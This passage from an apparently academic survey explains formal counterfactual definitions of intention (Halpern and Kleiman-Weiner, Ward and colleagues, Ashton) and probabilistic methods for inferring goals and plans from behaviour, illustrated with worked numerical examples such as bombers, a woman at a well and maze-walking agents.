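Bombing is worth 7 to both pilots in every row. The last row shows why the test needs a further condition. Strategic Bomber would also stay at home if the factory's destruction and the deaths were both guaranteed, but it would be wrong to conclude that he intended both, because guaranteeing the factory's destruction alone would keep him at home. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore require the set of guaranteed results to be minimal, meaning that no smaller set within it would already remove the agent's reason to act.

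The test must sometimes guarantee several results at once, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show with the story of Louis, who plants a bomb at a lunch table because he wants both his cousin Rufus and a woman named Sibella dead. Each death is worth 50 to him, so (leaving aside the risk of prison) the bomb is worth 100. If Rufus were going to die of a heart attack anyway, not planting the bomb would be worth only 50, and Louis would still plant it to kill Sibella. The same holds if Sibella were going to die anyway. If we tested each death separately, neither would count as intended, which is absurd. Guaranteeing both deaths raises the value of doing nothing to 100, so Louis no longer has a reason to plant the bomb. Since guaranteeing only one death isn't enough to do this, the test counts both as intended.

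The full definition is as follows. Let *a* be the action that the agent took and U(*a*) its expected utility. Let R be the *reference set*, a set of other actions to compare it with. Write U(*b*; S) for the expected utility of doing *b* instead, while the results in the set S turn out as they would have under *a* and cause whatever they normally cause. The agent intends to affect a result if it belongs to some set S such that:

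- U(*a*) ≤ U(*b*; S) for at least one action *b* in R, and
- U(*a*) > U(*b*; T) for every action *b* in R and every set T that we get by removing one or more members of S.

This identifies the variables the agent meant to affect, but not the values he meant them to take. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung means to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, we don't want to say the surgeon intended the death. The last step of the definition is therefore that the agent intends whichever possible value of the variable has the highest expected utility. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that this fits ordinary speech poorly when that value is unlikely. A man who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win the jackpot, but it would be strange to say that he intends to.

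They define an intended *action* separately. An agent intends what he does if he had at least one alternative and none was better by his own standards. Under this definition, Davidson's climber, who is so upset by the thought of dropping his companion that he loses his grip, does not intend to let go because, they argue, he had no other option at that moment. This is plausible, but the verdict depends on how many options the modeller gives him. The definition also implies that a smoker who lights a cigarette he would rather not light does not intend to light it, which seems wrong.

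### Compared with what?

The bombers had only one alternative, staying at home. Most people have several, and the choice of reference set can then change the verdict.

Comparing a choice with every alternative can give the wrong result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a philanthropist, Daniel, who values each school or clinic he supports at 1 and pays 1 in overheads for running any programme. He chooses a programme that supports five schools and four clinics, for a total of 8, over one that supports two schools and five clinics, for 6. If the number of schools were fixed at five whatever he did, he would switch to the second programme, which would then be worth 9, so he counts as intending to support the schools. If the number of clinics were fixed at four, he would not switch, because the second programme would be worth only 5. This test would imply that Daniel intended to support only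 schools, although he cares about schools and clinics equally. If we instead compare his choice only with doing nothing, he intended both, because doing nothing would be worth 5 with just the schools guaranteed and 4 with just the clinics, but 9 with both, which is more than the 8 he gets from the first programme.

Comparing an action only with doing nothing can also miss an intended result. Suppose a bystander can save either George or both Tom and Jim, but saving Tom and Jim would ruin his new shoes. He values each life saved at 10, ruined shoes at −10.5, and the trouble of any rescue at −1. He saves George, for a total of 9, rather than Tom and Jim, for a total of 8.5. If his choice is compared with doing nothing, his only intended result is that George lives, since the shoes would have stayed clean anyway. If it is compared with saving Tom and Jim, he also intended to keep his shoes clean,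 because saving the two men would have totalled 19 if the shoes were safe regardless. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner want their definition to capture this second intention, so they include the morally expected action in the reference set.

They acknowledge that so much freedom might look ad hoc. But the question "why did he do that?" usually implies a comparison with something else he could have done. "Why did he save George rather than nobody?" and "why did he save George rather than Tom and Jim?" are different questions, and both have true answers.

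### Particular outcomes in particular circumstances

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this test and correct part of it. They use causal influence models, which are diagrams whose arrows run from the agent's decision, through the events it affects, to the agent's utility. In their first and simplest definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good as the chosen one, were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she wouldn't bother if they were sure to grow anyway.

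An agent can intend a result only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision to the result and from there to the agent's utility. When Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car, no path leads from the car to anything Bob cares about, so he did not intend to destroy it. A result can have such a path and still be unintended, however. Strategic Bomber cares about the children, so a path leads from their deaths to his utility, and only the calculation shows that he did not intend them to die.

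Ward and colleagues' main correction is to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's last step, which picks out the best possible outcome. They describe a recommender algorithm that is rewarded when a user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the algorithm, but no recommendation can cause it. Under the older definition, the algorithm intends the user to keep watching only in the cases where the user falls asleep. This is backwards, because the recommendation makes no difference in those cases.

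Ward and colleagues guarantee an outcome only in some of the possible circumstances, which they call settings, and require both the set of settings and the set of outcomes to be minimal. Suppose an operation costs 1 and has a 30% chance of saving a life worth 10. Operating is worth 3 - 1 = 2, and not operating is worth 0, because the patient would certainly die. If the patient were guaranteed to survive in just the settings where the operation would have worked, not operating would be worth 3, which is more than operating, so the surgeon intends survival in those settings. The surgeon doesn't intend death in the other settings, because the patient dies in them whatever the surgeon does, and a minimal set leaves out guarantees that change nothing. Ward and colleagues prove that, under their definition, an agent's decision always causes what the agent intends, at least in the agent's own model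 of the world.

Ward and colleagues also give a version for observers who don't know the agent's utilities. The observer fixes the outcome and sees whether the agent does something else, rather than calculating whether another action would become as good. The two versions agree if the agent would make the best choice after any such change and would keep its original action only when that action is strictly better. These conditions are demanding, and they cause difficulties in Ward and colleagues' own trials of the method on language models.

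### Definitions from criminal law

In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) starts from criminal law, reasoning that a programmer is safer with a definition that a court might share. Lawyers distinguish *direct* intent, where a person acts to bring about a result, from *oblique* intent, where the result is a side effect that the person knew was virtually certain. In England, oblique intent can meet the intent requirement for murder.

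On Ashton's definition, an agent directly intends a result if the agent had alternatives, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that the action could cause it, and aimed at it. The result need not be likely. An assassin who fires from very far away and happens to hit the target still intended to hit it. Anything that must happen first for an intended result to occur is also directly intended.

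For oblique intent, the agent must be almost certain that the side effect will follow, either from the action or from the action's success. In a standard example of the second case, a man puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance, with no wish to kill the passengers. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off, their deaths are very unlikely. But they are almost certain *if* his plan works, so he obliquely intends them.

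In a companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test to a plane owner whose bomb is sure to work. The payout is worth 100 to him, going shopping instead is worth 1, and the deaths are worth some negative number *k*, so bombing is worth 100 + *k*. If the passengers were going to die anyway, shopping would be worth 1 + *k*, and he would still plant the bomb. Because *k* cancels out, the deaths count as unintended under the test however much or little he minds them, so Ashton adds oblique intent as a second category.

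Oblique intent is easier to establish than direct intent because it requires only the agent's probabilities, not his utilities. But it also covers incidental results. Ashton notes that the plane owner obliquely intends not to go shopping. This may not matter to a court concerned with the deaths, but it means that we can infer little about an action's place in a plan from oblique intent.

Direct intent should separate the two bombers better, but one clause of Ashton's definition prevents it. An agent meets the condition about aiming if it aimed at the result or desired it, or if it passed over an alternative that was less likely to cause it. Strategic Bomber could have stayed at home, which was less likely to kill the children, so under this definition he directly intends their deaths, just as Terror Bomber does. Ashton asks whether the clause is too strong and defends it as a reflection of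 what courts do when they can't observe a defendant's state of mind. If a man points a loaded gun at someone's head and fires, we may infer that he meant harm. The clause is therefore a reasonable rule of evidence in some cases, but including it in the definition removes the distinction that the definition is supposed to draw.

### A pilot who likes flying

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test gives the right answers about both bombers, who fly only for what the raid achieves. Suppose a third pilot cares nothing about the factory or the children and volunteers because he enjoys flying. Flying has a net value of 3 to him, and staying at home has a value of 0. Staying at home would still be worth 0 if the factory's destruction or the children's deaths were guaranteed, so he would still have a reason to fly.

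So the pilot intends the action and none of its results. This is a good formal counterpart of doing something for its own sake, which Creel and colleagues had ruled out. But it depends on leaving his enjoyment out of the list of results. If the modeller adds enjoyment as a variable that flying causes, we can guarantee it to a man who stays at home. Staying is then worth 3, and flying becomes a means to enjoyment, although nothing about the pilot has changed. It is also unclear what we would be guaranteeing, because the enjoyment of flying is hard to have at home, and a pilot offered something that felt the same might not want it. Ashton similarly questions whether the plane owner should get any utility from an insurance payout in the impossible case where the plane never exploded.

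A fourth pilot wants to destroy the factory and also enjoys flying. Bombing is worth 11 to him: 10 for the factory, -2 for the deaths and 3 for the enjoyment. If the factory's destruction is guaranteed, staying at home is worth 10, so he still goes. He also goes if the deaths are guaranteed, since staying is then worth -2, or 8 if the factory's destruction is guaranteed too. According to the test, he intends neither result, even though he may have spent a week studying maps of the factory. If we count enjoyment as a result, he intends both the factory's destruction and the enjoyment, because guaranteeing both makes staying at home worth 13, while guaranteeing only one isn't enough to keep him there.

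Once the factory's destruction is certain, only the rest of the raid can affect the pilot's decision. The rest is worth -2 - 1 = -3 to Strategic Bomber, so he stays at home, but -2 + 3 = 1 to the fourth pilot, so he flies. The factory's destruction passes the test on its own only if the rest of the raid, taken together, gives the pilot no reason to go.

This makes verdicts depend on things that should be irrelevant, such as the price of fuel. Suppose a pilot like Strategic Bomber hates the enemy and *welcomes* the children's deaths, valuing them at +2. If the mission costs 1, bombing is worth 11, while staying at home would be worth only 10 even if the factory were destroyed anyway. The deaths therefore count as intended along with the factory's destruction. If fuel prices rise and the mission costs 3, bombing is worth only 9, so the certain destruction of the factory would be enough to keep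 him at home. The deaths then count as a welcome side effect.

A better reference set solves the fourth pilot's problem. Suppose he could also fly the same route and drop nothing, which would be worth 3. With the factory's destruction certain, that harmless flight is worth 13, more than the 11 for bombing. The factory now passes the test alone, whether or not we list enjoyment as a result, because he enjoys either flight equally. The harmless flight seems the right comparison for explaining why he dropped the bombs, while staying at home is better for explaining why he flew at all. The choice of comparison reflects Anscombe's point that people act intentionally under one description and not another.

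The reference set does not help with Davidson's woman with the drill, who wants to put up a shelf and also wants to annoy her neighbour. Suppose each result has a utility of 5 for her and drilling itself has a utility of −1, for a total of 9. Removing either result alone would not stop her from drilling, but removing both would, so under the definition she intended both. However, Davidson's point was that she may have had both reasons and acted on only one. The model includes how much she wants each result, but not which want led her to drill.

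### Which arrows to draw

Means and ends raise a similar difficulty. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, studying lowers a student's utility by 1, good grades raise it by 10, and the job they lead to raises it by another 10. Studying therefore gives her 19. If good grades were guaranteed, the job would follow and she would get 20 without studying, so she counts as intending to get the grades. If only the job were guaranteed, she would get 10 without studying, so she would still study. Guaranteeing both would remove her reason to study, but guaranteeing the grades alone already does that, so she doesn't count as intending to get the job, which is plainly wrong. The remedy is to add a variable for the sense of accomplishment that grades give her. Guaranteeing both the accomplishment and the job would then remove her reason to study, while guaranteeing only one would not, so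 she counts as intending to get the job.

The remedy is harmless for the student, but the same freedom to choose a model's variables can change whether somebody counts as having intended a death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his dying, and the collision stops the trolley, the bystander intends the collision but not the death. If the model has a single variable for the man's death, and the death stops the trolley, the bystander intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the second model suits someone who can't imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him.

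Bennett's puzzle about Terror Bomber, who needs the children only to seem dead, has the same structure. If the diagram has an arrow from the deaths to the appearance of death, and another from there to the loss of morale, then guaranteeing the deaths makes staying at home worth 8, so he intends them. If separate arrows run from the bombs to the deaths and to the appearance of death, then guaranteeing the deaths alone makes staying at home worth -2, so he doesn't intend them. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so philosophers who disagree about the bomber can each choose a diagram that supports their view.

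## Probabilistic models that infer goals and plans from conduct

Formal definitions of intention start from what an agent wants and believes, but an observer usually has to infer what people want from what they do. She can do this with Bayes' rule if she knows how probable the conduct is under each hypothesis. In the example of the light flicking three times across the street, we made those probabilities up. Since the late 1980s, computer scientists and psychologists have looked for ways to calculate them.

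Computer scientists call the problem of inferring a plan from some of the actions in it *plan recognition*, or *goal recognition* when they want to know only the goal and not the steps. It is the reverse of planning, which starts with a goal and looks for actions that lead to it.

### Plans in a library

Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman, at Brown University, wanted a program that could understand simple stories. A person who reads that Jack went to the liquor store assumes he means to buy a drink, although the sentence doesn't say so. Their program combined the words of the story with a library of plans, each with slots for the people, objects and steps involved, to build a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which arrows show which variables influence others, and each variable has probabilities attached. *Dynamic Construction of Belief Networks*, from the same group, explains how they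 kept the network small. The program adds a liquor-shopping plan when the story mentions the liquor store, but it doesn't add explanations for events the story doesn't mention, such as Jack dying. In *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition* (1991), the program picks the plans with the highest probability. Charniak and Goldman developed the method further in a 1993 paper.

Charniak and Goldman (1989) point out in *Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life* that people draw bolder conclusions from stories than from life. If Jack takes Mary to a restaurant and the menu is in French, a reader expects trouble, even though real diners at French restaurants mostly manage. Charniak and Goldman traced the difference to a single number in their network, the prior probability that an object somebody has noticed is the one a plan needs.

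Suppose a plan to fetch water needs a bucket, and there is a bucket standing by the door. Let R be the probability that an arbitrary object is a bucket, and E the probability that this object is the one the plan would use. Under the model's assumptions, noticing the bucket multiplies the odds of the plan by about 1 + E/R, as long as E is small. If R is one in a thousand and E is one in ten thousand, the multiplier is 1.1, so noticing the bucket is almost no evidence for the plan. If E is one in a hundred, the multiplier is about 11. E is higher in a story because the writer chose what to mention. If writers are a hundred times more likely to mention an object when it has a role in the plan, E is a hundred times higher for an object they mention.

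This reasoning works only if the person who chose the facts knew the plan. Someone who lists a neighbour's odd behaviour does not know what the neighbour is planning, and could probably make a similar list about anyone on the street. An observer who reads the list like a story, as if its author knew the plan, will be far too confident.

Charniak and Goldman wanted to base their probabilities on statistics but admitted that they had no idea how to collect them. Their method also had trouble with long sequences of behaviour because, according to *Probabilistic State-Dependent Grammars for Plan Recognition*, a later paper by other researchers, the network grows with each new observation until the calculation becomes impractical. In *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, Goldman, Geib and Miller (1999) therefore modelled how people carry out plans. This let evidence add up over time even when someone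 switched back and forth between several plans, but an observer still needed a list of plans to begin with.

### Inverse planning

An observer doesn't need statistics about buckets if she can work out what someone who wanted water would do. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) builds a theory of how people understand each other on this idea. It opens with the example of a woman who is walking down the street when she suddenly stops, turns round and runs the other way. She may be erratic, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand.

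To compare such explanations, Baker and colleagues needed a model of planning that they could use in reverse, to infer goals from actions. They used Markov decision problems, which specify the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the results and cost of each action. Their agents move around a simple maze. A step up, down or sideways costs 1, as does standing still, and a diagonal step costs √2. The costs stop when the agent reaches its goal. The value of an action is therefore minus the total cost of reaching the goal when starting with that action.

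A perfect planner would always choose the action with the highest value. Real people are less reliable, so the model makes better actions more probable without making them certain:

P(action | goal, situation) = exp(β × value of the action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and β measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. Suppose a man at a fork can get home in 4 steps by going left or 5 by going right, so the values are -4 and -5. If β is 0, he is equally likely to go either way. If β is 1, he goes left with probability 73%, and if β is 3, with probability 95%.

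The observer can then apply Bayes' rule. The man might instead be going to the station, which is 4 steps away by the right-hand path and 5 by the left. If β is 1, a step to the left multiplies the odds that he is going home rather than to the station by about 2.7, and three such choices in a row multiply them by about 20.

When β is high, the model fits people who take the shortest path very well, but a single wrong turn almost rules out the right goal. A model with a low β fits nearly every path moderately well but none closely, so the observer learns slowly.

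The same movements can be strong evidence of an agent's goal in one maze and no evidence in another. In some of the mazes, a wall stands between the agent and two possible goals, A and B. If the wall is solid, the agent has to walk around it to reach either goal, so the route doesn't show which one it is heading for. If the wall has a gap that offers a shorter way to B, walking around it is evidence that the goal is not B.

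The woman who turned round in the street could have three explanations, and Baker and colleagues wrote a version of the model for each. In the simplest version, she has one fixed goal, and the only possible explanation for her turn is noise, which means a low β. Another version gives her a small probability of changing her goal after each step. Yet another lets her visit a subgoal, such as a mailbox, on the way to her final goal. (The version with changing goals came closest to people's own judgements in the first of their experiments.)

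A more flexible model is not always better. If we assume that people can change their goals freely after every step, only the last step counts as evidence of their current goal. The higher the assumed probability of changing goals, the faster earlier steps lose their value as evidence.

The observer can make predictions without settling on one goal, by working out what the agent would do next under each possible goal and averaging these predictions, weighted by how probable each goal now is. This is useful when an action fits several plans. For example, a chef who sends a line cook for two raw eggs may be planning a frittata or a soufflé.

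In these models the agent always knows the whole maze. If a real walker hadn't noticed the gap in the wall, walking round the wall would be no evidence against B. Baker and colleagues sketch a wider theory in which the observer infers beliefs as well as goals, but do not implement it in their 2009 paper. Inferring beliefs matters because an observer who assumes that the ignorant man at the pump knows everything about the water will conclude that he is willing to poison people.

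### What it would cost to avoid an action

Observers often see only part of what someone does, but Baker and colleagues' model needs an unbroken record from the start, as well as the value of each action in each situation for every goal. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, Ramírez and Geffner (2010) independently developed a method that allows gaps in the record and uses ordinary planning software for the difficult computation.

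A year earlier, Ramírez and Geffner had proposed that a goal explains some actions if at least one optimal plan for that goal includes them. This method needs no library of plans, only a description of what each action does. But it assumes that people never waste a step. They give the example of an agent who wanders across a grid towards one of six goals. No optimal plan for any of the six includes the agent's path, so the earlier method rules out all of them, including the one the agent eventually reaches.

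The new method runs the planning software twice for each goal. One run finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions, and the other finds the cheapest plan that doesn't. The difference, D, is the extra cost of avoiding the observed actions:

D = cost of the best plan without the observed actions − cost of the best plan with them

P(observations | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × D))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the agent could reach the goal just as easily without the actions, D is 0 and the probability is 50%. If it can't reach the goal without them, D is infinite and the probability is 1. If it could have reached the goal more easily without them, D is negative and the probability is below 50%.

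For example, two goals might have equal priors, with β set to 1. Avoiding the observed actions would raise the plan's cost by 2 if the agent had the first goal and lower it by 2 if the agent had the second. The likelihoods are then about 0.88 and 0.12, so the first goal has a posterior probability of about 88%.

In the grid example, Ramírez and Geffner work out the costs for two of the goals after six steps. The agent's path so far would have cost about 3.2 more than necessary if it were heading for goal A, but only about 0.8 more if it were heading for goal C. With β at 1, the likelihoods are about 0.04 and 0.30, so the path favours C over A by more than seven to one, though A is still possible. The most likely goals are A, B and C at first, then C and D, and after eleven steps only E, where the agent ends up.

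An action is stronger evidence for a goal if reaching that goal without it would take more moves. Suppose an agent that can't move diagonally goes straight up, and its goal could be directly above it, above and to the left, or above and to the right. Going up is an optimal first step towards all three. But an agent heading for the left or right goal could equally well have started with a sideways step, while an agent heading for the middle goal would have needed two extra moves to step aside and back again. With equal priors and β at 1, the middle goal gets a probability of about 47% and the others about 27% each. The true goal can therefore get a lower probability than another goal even when the agent has made no mistakes. Ramírez and Geffner consider this entirely reasonable, because the action was more likely given the other goal.

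The method uses only the best plan of each kind, without counting equally good alternatives, and this shortcut can mislead. Suppose there are four equally short routes to the baker's, only one of which passes the church, and we see a woman pass the church. If she picked a route at random, the probability of this would be 25%, but the method gives 50%, because the best route past the church is as short as the best route that avoids it. Ramírez and Geffner point out the problem and say the shortcut is reasonable when the best plans are unique or have different costs.

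They tested the method on six sets of problems. In one, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. When an exact planner was given a tenth of the actions, the true word was always among the most likely, but on average six words were tied as most likely. With half of the actions, about two words were tied. The exact planner took more than 20 minutes for each of these problems. A fast planner took under a minute, but then the true word was among the most likely only about half the time.

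The method can't tell Bratman's two pilots apart if one bomb would destroy both the munitions plant and the school, because both pilots would lose equally by not dropping it. The observer would need to see a choice in which one pilot stands to lose more than the other.

### Plans that go wrong

People also fail to reach their goals, sometimes permanently. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses a maze in which an agent wants one of three gems behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one case, the agent wants the blue gem and uses its key on the first door in the way, without realising that it needed to collect two other keys first, so it can never reach the gem.

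Ramírez and Geffner's method fails here because no plan that includes the agent's actions reaches the blue gem, so it assigns the agent's actual goal a probability of zero. Adding noise to each action, as Baker and colleagues do, also works poorly. An agent that goes back for a forgotten key then looks like one that has taken several random steps in the wrong direction, and the observer can keep inferring that the agent wants the wrong gem long after it has turned round.

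Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead put the imperfection into the planning. Their agent searches for a plan but stops after exploring a limited number of situations. The limit varies at random, and very long searches are rare. The agent then carries out the best partial plan it has found and plans again from wherever that leads. The search is also slightly random, though it tends to explore the more promising situations. Such an agent acts sensibly on plans that may be short-sighted, like someone who drives to a shop and then finds that it has closed.

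An observer can't add up the probabilities of all the partial plans such an agent might have made, because there are far too many. The algorithm, *Sequential Inverse Plan Search*, keeps a small set of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. Whenever the agent moves, the algorithm gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move. It occasionally drops the worst guesses, and it can bring back a goal that has become plausible again. It extends a guessed plan only when the agent reaches its end, so it doesn't have to work out complete plans for every goal in advance.

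In the case of the wasted key, the algorithm cannot yet identify which of the three gems the agent is after when the agent picks up the key. It rules out the red gem when the agent walks past that gem's door. It settles on the blue gem when the agent unlocks the first door on the way to it, even though unlocking that door makes the blue gem impossible to reach.

In a test with 20 possible cyberattacks, the algorithm gave the true goal an average probability of 0.56 after a quarter of the actions. A standard method that puts the noise into the actions gave it only 0.05, no better than chance. The standard method mostly failed for lack of computing time, so this result doesn't show that the theory behind it is wrong. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues supplied the agent's path in advance, the standard method ranked the right attack first more often than their own algorithm did. The test agents were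 planners of the kind their algorithm assumes, but it also did reasonably well with real people. In tests with five volunteers, three quarters of the way through, it ranked the right goal first in 79% of cases in the maze and 73% in a word-spelling task.

The model still leaves out much of what people mean by a plan. The observer considers a short list of possible goals and treats each as an end in itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues name this as a limitation, since people usually want one thing for the sake of another.

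### Asking a language model

A large language model can infer an agent's goal without planning software. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), Gusmão, Oren and colleagues gave four models a description of a planning problem, a list of possible goals and some of an agent's actions, and asked how probable each goal was. They compared the answers with a method that calculates what fraction of each goal's *landmarks* the observer has seen. Landmarks are steps that every plan for a goal must include.

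The landmark method ranked the true goal first, or tied for first, in 45% of the problems when given a tenth of the actions and in 99% when given all of them. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's best model at the time of the test, went from 47% to 79%. The older GPT-4o scored 44% with a tenth of the actions and 45% with all of them, and did worse in between. It apparently had reasonable priors but hardly updated them, as if the actions were about equally likely whatever the goal.

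A small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, went from 67% to 97%. Its early lead over the landmark method is less impressive than it looks. Given a tenth of the actions, it produced about five goals tied for most likely, compared with one or two for the landmark method, and a longer list is more likely to include the correct goal.

### A woman at a well

The methods so far compare one goal with another. To infer whether somebody does something for its own sake, as a means or from habit, we need to add these possibilities to the comparison.

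Every morning a woman walks to the well at the edge of her village. She may be going for the walk, for water, or from habit. We'll give these hypotheses invented prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One morning we get close enough to see that she is carrying a bucket. Later we hear that a cart has delivered water to her house, and that day she stays at home.

| | For the walk | For water | From habit |
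|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Probability of carrying a bucket | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Posterior after seeing the bucket | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Probability of staying at home after a delivery | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Posterior after she stays at home | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

To update on the bucket, we multiply each prior by the number below it, which gives 0.025, 0.27 and 0.10. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.395, gives the posteriors, which we use as the priors for the day of the delivery.

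The bucket is good evidence against the walk, because few people take a bucket on a walk for pleasure. But it favours water over habit by only 1.8 to 1, since a woman who once fetched water every day may still pick up the bucket without thinking. Her staying at home favours water over habit by 8 to 1, because a habit doesn't depend on whether she needs the water. It would take three or four independent sightings of the bucket to shift the odds as far. Repeated sightings would not be independent, just as the flicks of the light on successive nights are not.

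If she had gone to the well despite the delivery, habit would have been the most probable hypothesis at about 54%, with water at 32% and the walk at 14%. Water would still have been possible because she might not have known about the delivery or might have wanted more.

An inverse planner could supply some of the numbers in the table. If carrying a bucket on a pleasure walk is worth −3 to her and β is 1, she takes one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(3)), or about 0.05. The planner could not supply the habit column, which needs another source, such as her past behaviour.

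The 95% is also only a share of the probability among the three listed hypotheses. She might instead go for both the water and the walk, and stay at home on the day of the delivery because one reason alone is not enough to get her out of the house. If we learned that she had been in bed with a fever that day, all three hypotheses would predict that she would stay at home, and the posteriors would return to what they were after we saw the bucket.

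### Agents and devices

The habit hypothesis is one way of saying that behaviour has no current goal. A more general version would cover thermostats and falling stones as well as people. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we can explain anything either mechanically or by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, and that some things are easier to explain one way than the other. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but then we would have to explain why it wants to get there along a parabola. For a thermostat, both descriptions are about equally simple. For a program that plays the board game Go, a mechanical description is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

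Orseau and colleagues calculate how likely it is that observed behaviour came from an agent rather than a device. They describe a *device* by a rule from inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right", and an *agent* by what it is trying to achieve. The observer averages over many possible devices to get the probability of the behaviour if it came from a device, and over possible goals and error rates to get its probability if it came from an agent. If the prior odds are even, the likelihood ratio of agent to device equals the odds that the behaviour came from an agent.

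They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible agents were each trying to reach one of the balloons. For the possible devices, each move depended only on what was directly in front of them and their last move.

When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 that it was a device. A clumsy route to the blue balloon, which took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, still gave odds of nearly 100,000 to 1 in favour of an agent, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and a simple device would be unlikely to get there at all.

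In another case the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. If each agent had to keep the same goal throughout, the odds were about a trillion to one in favour of a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the odds were about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent. The arithmetic was correct in both cases, but the first calculation produced extreme odds even though its hypotheses did not include an agent that changes its goal.

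We should be similarly careful with the triangle that followed the walls, which the method classed as a device. Someone might say it wanted to avoid the walls, but Orseau and colleagues reply that this seems less like a purpose once we have the simple rule about turning. They may be right, but wall-avoidance was not among the four goals they listed, so the calculation did not test it.

The method has a different weakness when movement is random. Both hypotheses predicted 100 random steps very badly, but the device hypothesis did slightly better, so the method gave a 92% probability that the triangle was a device. The posterior only compares the explanations with each other, so an observer should also check the likelihoods themselves to see whether either explanation is any good, or add a hypothesis of pure chance.

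Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency "relative" because it depends on the observer's priors and on which descriptions she finds simple. They also describe an ideal observer who considers every device that a computer program could specify and gives shorter programs higher priors. Some of these programs work out how to reach a goal and then carry out the plan, so for this observer any agent is also a device, and describing it as one requires only some extra code. The length of that code limits how strong the evidence for agency can become, however cleverly the system behaves.

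### Measuring goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how strongly behaviour points towards a given goal by comparing that goal with pure chance as an explanation of the behaviour. In their main example, a mouse in the middle of a row, with cheese on its left or its right, moves towards the cheese 80% of the time.

They first find the best prediction that somebody could make who knew only that the mouse was trying, with some degree of skill, to get the cheese. To avoid assuming anything more about the mouse, they make the predicted behaviour as random as it can be at each level of skill. This is the *maximum-entropy* principle, and it leads back to the formula exp(β × value) from inverse planning. They then choose the β that predicts the mouse best, and compare the result with random guessing:

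goal-directedness = highest value, over all β, of the average of [ln P(action taken | goal, β) − ln(1 / number of options)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For this mouse, the best prediction is an 80% chance of moving towards the cheese. The average of the first term is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. For random guessing it is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The goal-directedness is the difference, about 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores about 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

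The score measures the average evidence per trial. For the 80% mouse, each trial adds an average of 0.19 to the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio between "trying to get the cheese, with this skill" and "moving at random". Ten trials would typically multiply the odds of the goal by about 7, compared with 1,024 for the perfect mouse.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, and that the score is always zero for a result the agent can't influence. The score also doesn't distinguish between seeking a result and avoiding it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always runs towards it, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

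Success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal than success at a hard one. In a grid with a cliff along one edge, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to four, and the scores of the best possible agents fell because doing well now took less effort. But when they searched for the goal that best fitted the agents' behaviour, instead of using the true one, the score stayed high. The agents always went to the nearest target square, so they looked as if they wanted that square in particular. In the same way, a woman who would be happy with water from any of three wells, but always goes to the nearest, will seem to want water from that well in particular.

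One of their theorems concerns means and ends. Suppose an agent's decisions are connected to a distant result only through a nearer one, as when a woman can make tea only if she has water in the house. The agent's score for the nearer result is then at least as high as the score for the distant one. An observer can therefore find evidence of a goal without tracing its later consequences. But it also means that a high score for water can't show that the woman wants water for its own sake.

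The measure also cannot distinguish habits from goals, because it compares the goal hypothesis only with chance. If the woman goes to the well every morning out of habit and comes home with water, she scores as highly for getting water as a woman who goes because she is thirsty. Orseau and colleagues' method could at least compare the two explanations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal might still predict behaviour when circumstances change, while a spurious one would not, but they leave this to future work. They also warn that observation alone is not enough to calculate the score, because the observer must be able to try other ways of behaving in the same surroundings and see the results.

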